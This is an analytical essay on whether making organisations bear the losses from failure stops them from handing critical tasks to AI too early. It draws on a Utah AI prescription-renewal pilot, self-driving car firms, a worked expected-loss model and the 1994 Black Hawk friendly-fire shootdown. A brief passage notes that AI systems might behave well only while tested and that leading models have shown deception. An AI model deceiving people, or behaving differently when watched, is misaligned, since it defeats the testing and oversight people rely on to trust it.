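# Whether sound incentives prevent premature delegation of critical tasks to AI

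## What premature delegation is and what the incentive claim says

Premature delegation means handing a dangerous task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone has good enough evidence that the system can do it. It is a concern in AI safety and AI governance, which draw on older research into accidents, automation and organisational behaviour, because airlines, hospitals and armies trusted machines with lives long before current AI. People who share the concern disagree about the cause. Some hold that organisations delegate too early only because somebody else bears the harm when things go wrong. If they are right, the remedy is to make the organisations that delegate bear the consequences themselves.

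Managers delegate work to subordinates every day. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that whether it is wise to delegate to an AI agent depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable. Delegating differs from using a tool because it transfers authority. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in their definition of delegation. A system that picks a drug dose has some authority over it, even if a doctor can overrule the choice, whereas a calculator has none.

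A *critical task* is one where failure can cause death, very large loss or irreversible damage. Delegating a critical task is *premature* when an AI system carries it out or makes its decisions before there is enough evidence of the system's reliability to justify giving up human checking.

Under that definition, whether a delegation was premature depends on the evidence for trusting the system, so the accident record alone cannot show it. A hospital that stops checking an untested system has delegated prematurely, even if it has no accidents for the next ten years. If a hospital has tested its system for years and has good grounds for trusting it, a later freak failure does not make the delegation premature.

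### Formal handover and growing reliance

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts 400 medication orders a day, and a team of pharmacists approves each one before the drug goes to the ward. If it takes two minutes to check an order properly against the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs, checking takes more than thirteen hours of staff time a day.

After a year, the hospital's medication safety committee looks at how often the pharmacists have overruled the system, decides the number is small enough, and signs a new policy that sends orders for 150 listed drugs straight to the dispensary. This is a *formal handover*. It has a date and signatures, a doctor who thinks it came too soon knows whom to write to, and the committee can reverse it.

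Suppose the committee never meets. In the first month, the pharmacists open the chart for every order and reject one in twenty. The vendor improves the system, and by the tenth month they reject one in five hundred, which is less than one a day for the whole team. After approving several hundred good orders in a row, a pharmacist with a growing queue starts approving each order in five seconds from the summary line. The policy has not changed, and the log still contains a human approval for every order. But if the system drafts a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner, the drug will reach the patient almost as surely as under the committee's policy. This is called *growing reliance*, when a person still approves the system's work but no longer checks it.

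*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that sets out the options can gain real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, offers a limited example of both routes, with growing reliance followed by a formal handover. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for an action. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users weren't reading the prompts. Users did, however, reject 39% of the assistant's plans, which suggests that they object more readily when something makes them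 stop and look. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in place of the prompts for most individual and team users.

Growing reliance involves no such announcement. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, would require every team to keep a register of what it has delegated and why, and treats implicit delegation as a violation. But the pharmacists in the tenth month would leave the register blank, because they aren't aware of having delegated anything.

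### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, draws a different distinction in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comment. People hand off *trust* when they put an AI system in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not to. They hand off *decisions* when the system makes the choices in practice, including when a human who is technically "in the loop" goes along with whatever it recommends.

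The hospital could hand off trust without handing off decisions, for example by letting the AI system alter the software that runs the infusion pumps while doctors still choose every drug and dose. The pharmacists who approve orders from the summary line have handed off both, because no other check would stop a bad order from reaching the patient. The group's rough test for decisions compares the AI system to a child king's grand vizier. The king may hold all the legal power, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. Similarly, by the tenth month, anyone who wants to know what the patients will be taking should study the AI system and can mostly ignore the pharmacists.

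The group expects, though not confidently, that most powerful actors in charge of AI programmes will hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop well after that person has become a hindrance. A reader of the draft thought "handing off trust" was hard to define. The reader pointed out that a company's employees could also destroy it if they all chose to, yet nobody would naturally say the shareholders had handed off trust. The reader also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like "I'm handing off trust now". This doubt matters more for incentives than the problem of definition, because people who don't feel they are making a decision won't stop to weigh the consequences of failure.

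### A signed handover in Utah

Utah has made about as explicit a formal handover as one could ask for. In January 2026 the state waived certain licensing rules so that Doctronic, an AI company, could renew existing prescriptions for some 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three stages. Doctors review the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, then those of the next 1,000 afterwards, and from then on a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the first two figures as applying to each group of medicines, which would mean a good deal more checking.)

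Whether renewal is a critical task depends on the drug. Most drugs on the list are low risk, according to the health law scholar Michelle Mello in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and wrongly renewing any of these can kill a patient.

Whether the handover is premature is still disputed. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and called for an immediate suspension. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about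 three months in, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

In August doctors were still reviewing the renewals. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle described the arrangement as "Doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work." That could describe the pharmacists in the tenth month, but the early figures suggest that the doctors were reading the renewals, since the first reviewing doctor agreed with only 91% of those the system recommended. The figure rises to 97% when it includes cases where a second doctor sided with the system. Nonalgorithmic reports that by the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and that both reviewing doctors had disagreed with it over safety in 13 renewals.

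The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set a numerical standard of evidence for Legion, a second company, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Doctors and the system must agree in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Those thresholds would expose a system that is often wrong, but they are much less useful for detecting rare, disastrous errors, which may be the ones that matter in a critical task. An error that occurs in one renewal in 10,000 has only about a 12% chance of appearing even once in 1,250 reviewed cases.

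### What the incentive claim says

Hardly anyone defends premature delegation as such. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where two different views of AI agree. The *AI 2027* side thinks AI will probably transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* likens AI to electricity or the internet and expects its effects to arrive gradually. Both sides agreed that current AIs should not have "autonomous control over critical systems", and gave extreme examples such as data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* side added that handing over important responsibilities might make sense one day, after someone had rigorously shown the systems to be aligned with human intentions or adequately controlled.

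The agreement leaves open what would prevent such a handover. The statement also predicts that, until AI can do virtually everything people can, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they "become convinced" that the systems are reliable enough. But an industry can become convinced that a system is reliable when it isn't. The disagreement starts with whether industries' confidence will match the evidence, and what would make it do so.

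On the incentive view, a hospital delegates prematurely when it would bear too little of the loss from a disaster. Let *B* be what the hospital saves each year by dropping the pharmacists' check, *p* the added yearly chance of a disaster on the available evidence, *L* the loss if it happens, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on the hospital. A self-interested hospital drops the check when *B* > *s* × *p* × *L*. Counting everyone's losses, it should do so only when *B* > *p* × *L*. Suppose the saving is $500,000, the added chance is 2% and the loss is $50 million. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, so the check is worth keeping. A hospital that would bear the whole loss keeps it, but one that would bear only a quarter has an expected loss of $250,000 and drops it.

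Incentives are *sound* when whoever decides to delegate bears the full expected loss from failure as well as receiving the benefit. It is easy to accept that unsound incentives are *one* cause of premature delegation, and the arithmetic above provides most of the argument. The incentive view goes further and makes them the *only* cause, so that premature delegation does not happen where incentives are sound. Narayanan and Kapoor lean toward this view because they think poorly controlled AI is bad business. The stronger claim is the one that needs testing, because only it implies that correcting the incentives would be enough.

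Unlike the weaker claim, the stronger one assumes that the hospital's estimate of the risk matches the evidence. The hospital acts on its own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose it bears the whole loss, but after a quiet year its managers put the chance at 0.5%, although the evidence still points to 2%. Their expected cost is $250,000 again, so they drop the check. Underestimating the risk fourfold has the same effect as bearing only a quarter of the loss. A defender of the incentive view can answer that people with everything to lose will take the trouble to get the estimate right. Perhaps they will, but that is a claim about how people behave, and liability alone doesn't guarantee it.

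### What would count against it

The incentive claim is that unsound incentives are the only cause of premature delegation. One clear case of premature delegation by people who knew they stood to lose heavily from a failure would therefore refute the claim as worded, but only a pattern of such cases would change what a regulator should do.

Cases with bad incentives cannot refute the claim, however badly they end. The Utah pilot is an example. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration, according to medical researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the pilot agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but it also requires the company to protect the state agencies that approved the pilot from claims arising from the company's work. If the pilot harmed people, a defender of the incentive view could fairly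 reply that those who signed the agreement were never going to bear the full consequences. The case would not do much to support the view either, because people with rival views also accept that those who escape the consequences will be careless.

A usable case also has to identify who made the choice. Barings, a 230-year-old British bank, collapsed in 1995 after its managers let one trader, Nick Leeson, control both the trading and the office that recorded it. To judge how strong the incentive to be careful was, we need to know what each of those managers stood to lose, not only that the bank lost everything. Growing reliance on AI makes the decision-maker even harder to identify, because the person approving the output chooses when to stop checking it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put into verifying AI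 output, and whose private costs may not match the standards their institution sets. For example, a hospital may be liable for all the damages from an error, while the tired pharmacist who approved the output bears almost none of them.

Defenders of the incentive view can explain away nearly any case of premature delegation, since there will usually be a bonus, a deadline or a tired employee somewhere in the chain. If any such pressure counts as an unsound incentive, the claim can never be proved wrong. It also isn't much use, because no real organisation could meet the standard. The fairest tests of the claim are cases in which the people who relied on a safeguard would themselves die without it.

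Two views dispute the claim that sound incentives prevent premature delegation. One, which builds on what the organisational scholar Scott Snook called practical drift, is that careful organisations gradually depart from their own safeguards without anyone deciding to. The other is that rules requiring oversight often have little effect on daily work, a gap that organisational scholars call decoupling.

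## The view that sound incentives are enough

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that companies that delegate carelessly mostly suffer for it themselves. This is part of a broader account of how AI will spread through society, and it is more modest than the claim that sound incentives are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor write that how well companies prevent accidents will depend both on their incentives and on progress in the methods of prevention, so a company could want to be careful and not know how.

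### Earning trust on smaller tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a power station.

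Most of the history Narayanan and Kapoor cite is of caution. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely make each round of testing much bigger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a list of about 50 ways institutions use software to inform decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

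But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is evidence against this view. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why complicated models spread slowly in medicine, but hospitals adopted this one because it had passed flawed tests.

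Good performance on small tasks can also be a poor guide to performance on large ones. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents agreed that an AI system can do well on average and still, in the worst case, behave far worse than any human would. Some systems might behave well only while people are testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can handle during development and after release. They may be right, but that depends on how good the tests are, and a company that would have to pay for all the damage can still have bad tests.

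### Why carelessness should not pay

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect companies to be constantly tempted to cut people out and let AI systems do whole jobs. But they also expect the added risk to hold companies back, because it would be harder for people to see what the systems were doing and to control them.

This is hard to reconcile with what they write about having a human approve every action. They think this gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the human starts approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. If a less safe competitor can win, then less safe AI does make business sense, at least until it causes an accident. They respond that companies rarely have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing, because cheaper kinds of oversight,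 such as audits and monitoring, are available.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect the market to manage on its own. They note that companies in many industries have competed by cutting corners on safety, including American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Passengers could not easily tell a safe steamboat from a dangerous one, so an owner who bought a better boiler gained little from it, and other people bore much of the cost of an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that companies stop competing this way once regulators make them bear the costs of poor safety. Regulators can do this with inspections, liability for damage, or labels that show customers what they are buying.

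The incentive view is most persuasive here because the remedy has a long record, though that remedy has tended to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, date the race in mining from the nineteenth century into the early twentieth. Regulators in each of these industries were ending a race that had already begun, so the record is good evidence that incentives can correct carelessness but weaker evidence that they will prevent it.

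Narayanan and Kapoor extend the reasoning to countries, arguing that a government that lets companies deploy AI carelessly mostly exposes its own citizens to accidents, so it has no obvious reason to compete with other governments to lower standards. They contrast nuclear weapons, which countries did race to build, with nuclear power, where the dangers were local and the public in many countries turned against it.

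### Four self-driving companies

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI itself is a comparison of four companies that tried to build self-driving cars. They believe that differences in safety helped to cause the differences in the companies' commercial success. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reportedly had a strong safety culture, deployed its cars cautiously and volunteered information about them. It also had the best safety results. Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse results. It fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Critics often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers, and it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to know how much this would hurt the company.

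Waymo's progress since then roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what organisations do, because the company runs its cars with human supervisors first and removes them later. In July 2026 it was preparing to do without supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). California's regulator approved a large expansion in August (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). By early September Waymo was opening driverless rides to the public in three of the four cities, which brought its total to 14 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion that would take about a week.

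Tesla is the harder case, because it is still in business and has become bolder. It launched a driverless taxi, the Cybercab, in Austin in about September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the first two months, but they were less serious than the count suggests. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service with the Cybercab moving at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Nobody can use the count to compare Tesla with Waymo without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

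The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is also considering a complaint that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. It opened the file on 9 October. The complaint includes three videos as evidence, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no related crash or injury in a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles. Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, have a more serious record. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. They also noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes. This matters for the incentive view because customers can't punish a company for failures they don't know about.

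Four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and other differences between them could explain part of the result. A company with a rich and patient owner can both be careful and outlast its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, which seems to understate it, because the revoked licence is the clearest cause of failure they give.

A bigger difficulty is that Cruise and Uber lost their self-driving businesses only after they had been careless. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the threat of losing a licence as ever-present, yet Cruise deployed aggressively. Sound incentives should have prevented that behaviour rather than punishing it afterwards. A defender can answer that the incentives were not sound, because losing a licence hurts a company less than its cars might hurt everyone else. That may be true, but Cruise's managers may also have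 thought their cars were safer than they were, in which case a larger penalty might not have changed their minds.

### Harm that nobody can trace

Self-driving cars suit the argument because a crash can be traced to a time, a place and a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrasting case. Many people blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do, and tracing a particular harm to a particular product is extremely hard. Social media companies arguably neglected safety, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Market forces were arguably not enough, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to turn out like transport and others like social media.

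Mistakes in critical tasks could be easy or hard to detect. If an AI system prescribes ten times the right dose and the patient dies, the hospital will probably find out why. If a system puts a patient slightly too far down a waiting list and she dies before her appointment, it may not occur to anyone to ask whether the system was at fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and has dynamics of its own. They accept that a company could be so large that civilisation might collapse along with it, which would make its eventual bankruptcy little comfort. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They answer that governments should work to prevent such a concentration of power, which would be a bigger problem than the accident. They also accept that regulators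 might act too late if companies adopted AI fast enough, although in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask for regulation as well as markets, with safety rules to fill the gaps that markets leave. They would like most of this regulation to be ordinary. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a government needs unusually good reasons to restrict companies before any harm has appeared, to burden people who did not cause the harm, or to bypass normal lawmaking (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). Their argument is mainly about people who misuse AI, and they do not rule out precaution. For critical tasks, though, waiting for harm would be dangerous, because the first harm may be a disaster.

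### How much of the loss is enough

Suppose an oil company faces the same choice as the hospital with its pharmacists. It could let an AI system restart its refineries after maintenance without engineers approving each step. Each such restart would save two days of production, worth $2 million, but carry a 1% chance of a fire that the engineers would have prevented. The fire would do $500 million of damage. As before, *s* is the share of the loss that the company bears and *p* is the chance of disaster.

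If *s* is 0.2, fires cost the company an average of $1 million per restart (0.2 × 1% × $500 million). That is less than the $2 million saving, so the company drops the check. It gains an average of $1 million per restart, while everyone else loses an average of $4 million. If *s* is 1, the average cost to the company is $5 million, so it keeps the check.

The company's decision changes at *s* = 0.4, which supports the incentive view. Regulators would not have to get the incentives exactly right, because a company that bore only half of the loss would still keep its engineers.

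Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has pointed out that the more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to use it. If flying were dangerous enough, people would stop flying, and planes would then do little harm. This supports the incentive view even where incentives are poor. Take the oil company that bears only a fifth of the loss. Once the system fails in more than one restart in 50, the company's average cost rises above $2 million and it would rather use its engineers again. Its poor incentives lead it to make the wrong choice only when the failure rate is between 0.4% and 2%.

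This protection weakens when the harm falls mainly on people who don't use the technology. Garfinkel contrasts a bridge that might collapse under its users with a virus that might escape from a laboratory. If the oil company bore only 1% of the loss, it would keep using the system until the failure rate passed 40%.

Competition can weaken the protection too. During the Cold War, American policymakers weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness when deciding how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air. One of those bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want fewer such flights but little power to stop them. Garfinkel regards weapons of mass destruction as a special case because they can be enormously valuable to the country that owns them while most of the danger falls on others. This is a reason to treat military AI separately,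 as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but the incentive view then gives no grounds for expecting militaries to avoid delegating critical tasks to AI too early.

### What the company believes

Like the hospital, the oil company has to act on its own estimate of *p*. If its managers estimate *p* at 0.3%, they drop the check even when the company bears the whole loss. The table shows the managers' estimate of the average cost per restart, which they compare with the $2 million saving.

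| Share of the loss the company bears | Managers believe *p* is 1% | Managers believe *p* is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million: drop the check | $0.3 million: drop the check |
| 100% | $5 million: keep the check | $1.5 million: drop the check |

The managers could easily arrive at an estimate of 0.3%. Suppose the system has run 100 restarts with engineers watching, and they have never had to step in. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of this is 0.99^100, or 37%. With a rate of 0.3%, it is 74%. The clean run is therefore only twice as likely under the managers' estimate of 0.3% as under the true rate of 1%, so it is weak evidence for preferring one to the other.

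A hundred clean restarts show only that *p* is below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To justify dropping the check, the managers would need to know that *p* was below 0.4%, which would take about 750 clean restarts in a row. At 20 restarts a year, that would take more than 37 years, and the supplier would have replaced the software many times by then.

A defender of the incentive view can point out that sound incentives give managers a reason to find out the true failure rate. A company with $500 million at stake can afford a statistician. If the true failure rate is 1%, dropping the check loses the company an average of $3 million per restart, so the advice would pay for itself almost at once. A company that bore only a fifth of the loss would not have this reason to seek advice. But managers must suspect that they might be wrong before they pay for advice, and every clean restart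 makes them less likely to suspect it.

In theory, a court could correct for overconfidence by charging the company more than the damage it caused. If the managers put the risk at 0.3%, charging just over a third more than the damage would be enough. But the court would have to know how much the managers had underestimated the risk, and if it knew that, it could tell them the correct figure instead.

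### The boldest adopters

Managers can also err in the other direction and keep engineers in place long after the system has become safer without them. Even if overestimates and underestimates of the risk balance out across an industry, the companies that underestimate it are the ones that go ahead with delegation.

Suppose 40 oil companies estimate the failure rate, and their guesses are spread evenly between 0.2% and 1.8%. The average guess, 1%, is correct, but five companies will guess below 0.4% and drop the check, even if all 40 would bear their losses in full. At 20 restarts a year each, those five will average one fire a year between them. In a typical year, about four of them will have no fire and will save $40 million each, and their more careful rivals will presumably notice.

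The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies on a similar idea. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models in their work. When the reply was published, the US Defense Department had just signed $800 million of contracts with four of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies least well to these adopters, since they exclude the military and since an AI company might cause more damage than it could pay for.

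The group also argues that people can now use AI without asking their institutions. To adopt a tool like Epic's sepsis tool, a hospital's medical director has to sit through long meetings, approve millions of dollars in spending, hire specialists to install the software and send the doctors to be trained. A doctor who wants to ask ChatGPT about a patient only has to open a browser. The group cites a survey from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought the figure sounded right and described colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees any red flags.

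It gives similar figures for other professions. A 2024 study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. It also mentions press reports that the Trump administration might have used AI to work out its 2025 tariffs, because the odd formula matched what four popular AI models recommended when asked. The government denied this.

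In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that such figures combine very different uses. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even those doctors were behaving sensibly, because an unreliable system can still be useful for catching mistakes. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to ChatGPT.

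The gap between 76% and 12% is probably due largely to what the surveys asked. Neither figure measures how many doctors have stopped checking, which is what premature delegation requires. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about medicine, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for errors in a treatment plan has added a check. The figures are at least two years old, and the AI Futures Project predicted that they would only go up.

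Lawyers are a better example for the AI Futures Project. Some have filed documents citing nonexistent cases, and then had to admit that an AI system had made them up. They skipped a check that would have taken minutes, on work for which they were personally accountable. A defender of the view can still say that the incentives were too weak, since a fake citation is rarely a matter of life and death and a lawyer's embarrassment may be smaller than the client's loss. But these incidents also show how little an institution may know about what it has delegated. A law firm or hospital that would bear the consequences of a mistake cannot weigh the risk if its staff use AI without telling it, and the AI Futures Project notes that many people do so against company policy.

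## The view that careful organisations drift anyway, and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

An organisation can also lose its safeguards when nobody is hiding anything. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook called this *practical drift*, which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On this view, people who care about safety still depart from the rules, because on most days doing so makes the work easier and does no harm. Raising the penalties for failure may not help much if people never notice that they are giving up a safeguard.

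Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had been a victim of friendly fire, developed the idea from a single accident. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The accident bears on premature delegation because several groups each relied on checks that others were supposed to make, and those checks had stopped working. It did not involve AI, and no automated system recommended firing, whereas one did before American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

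### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies set up Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq, and barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Each day F-15s searched this no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before the main group of flights arrived. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that circled over Turkey, were supposed to track aircraft in the zone and warn pilots of danger. Army Black Hawks carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages and to the coalition's office in Zakhu, a town about six miles inside the zone. By April 1994 the operation had run for more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

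*Fratricide* (Owskey, 1996), a US Army War College paper, reconstructs the timing. The crews of the two Black Hawks entered the zone at about 10 a.m., reported to the AWACS and flew to Zakhu. At 10:50 they told the AWACS that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town much deeper in the zone. The controller acknowledged the call but did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up.

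At 11:12 the mountains hid the helicopters from the AWACS's radar. The F-15s entered the zone at 11:20. One minute later an AWACS controller assumed that the helicopters had landed and removed the last visual reminder of them, their symbol on the screen.

About two minutes later, the lead F-15 pilot detected something low and slow 40 miles away and reported it. A controller answered "clear", meaning his screen showed nothing there. At 20 miles the pilot reported it again, and this time the controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not mention friendly helicopters. By 11:26 the AWACS was receiving steady identification signals from the Black Hawks in the same place, but nobody on board told the F-15 pilots.

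The F-15 pilots tried to identify the aircraft electronically and failed. The lead pilot then flew past for a closer look, mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", which the lead pilot took as a yes. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. At about 11:30, ten minutes after entering the zone, each pilot fired one missile.

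### What had happened to the safeguards

An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes behind the shootdown. Several of the most important had been ordinary practice for months or years by then. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) traces the origins of many of these mistakes.

The daily flight order was supposed to tell every crew who else would be flying, when, and with which identification codes. For the Black Hawks, it listed "as required" instead of times. This was sensible enough, because helicopter missions changed with each day's needs and the Army's updates came too late for the next day's order. The helicopter crews normally radioed their movements to the AWACS instead, and its controllers passed the information on, which replaced a written safeguard with one that depended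 on people remembering to speak.

The rules also barred any aircraft from the zone until the fighters had searched it. Commanders had made an exception for the Black Hawks, which flew to Zakhu so often that waiting for the fighters each time would have held up their work. But nobody had told the fighter pilots. They believed they were first into the zone, so any aircraft already there looked like an intruder.

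Identification codes were meant to catch this kind of error. An F-15 could send a signal to an unknown aircraft, whose equipment would send back a coded reply. For one type of signal, Mode I, the operation used code 42 over Turkey and code 52 inside the zone. The Black Hawk crews routinely left theirs on 42. They did not know that the zone had its own code, and other Black Hawk pilots later told investigators that no one had ever corrected them. Each safe return with code 42 must have made it seem correct.

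The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios, called HAVE QUICK, and the Black Hawks did not. After the accident, the operation's commander testified that he had been told the helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights over Turkey as a safety measure, because they lacked the new radios. The standing orders told F-15 pilots to switch to an ordinary mode when talking to several other types of aircraft with old radios, but did not include Black Hawks among them. So the helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them, and could not have spoken to them even on the right frequency.

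Aboard the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The first was supposed to hand each aircraft over to the second at the border, but he normally didn't do this with helicopters. They usually stayed close to the border and soon came back, so the crews probably saw little point in handing them over twice for a few minutes' flying. On 14 April the helicopters flew much further in than usual. The first controller, who remained responsible for them, thought they were still near the border, and the second was not tracking them.

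This only partly explains the AWACS's silence. Several people on board could have seen the friendly signals on their screens. The Air Force's investigators found that the controllers shared a view that the Army's helicopters were not really part of the air operation. It was also the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of the two simulator sessions they were supposed to do. In that session, some of the team were missing, the maps were out of date and the list of friendly aircraft didn't include Black Hawks. The operation's leaders knew that new crews might not know local practice, so they sent experienced instructors on each crew's first flight. During the shootdown, one instructor was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and napped.

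An officer called the Airborne Command Element also flew on the AWACS, and could stop fighters from attacking. The rules required pilots to report to him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but the F-15 pilots didn't. The investigators' legal adviser later suggested that such calls "may not have been common practice", and since the officer could hear the pilots talking to the controllers, a separate call might have seemed redundant. He did hear them, but he was wondering whether the Iraqis had laid a trap, and he expected the pilots to ask for guidance before they did anything.

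The last safeguard was visual identification by the pilots. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three to four seconds and his wingman for two to three. According to Owskey, the fighters were flying at 450 knots and the helicopters at 130, and the lead pilot passed about 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above. At that difference in speed, an F-15 gains about 650 metres on a helicopter in four seconds. The lead pilot told investigators that he had stayed high for as long as he could because he was worried about gunfire from the ground and about crashing.

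Fighter pilots received little training in recognising Army helicopters, which they rarely met because fighters and helicopters flew at different heights. The Army had supplied the training photographs, which showed Black Hawks from the ground, as soldiers usually see them. None showed the extra fuel tanks that the two Black Hawks that were shot down carried on small wings, where a Hind carries its weapons.

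### What the inquiries blamed

The Air Force's Accident Investigation Board interviewed 137 witnesses and reported in six weeks. Its president, a major general, blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters. The Army and Air Force parts of the operation did not understand their responsibilities, nobody had fully integrated the helicopters with the other flights, and the AWACS crew made mistakes. The chain ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and his wingman, who had not identified them, did not tell him so.

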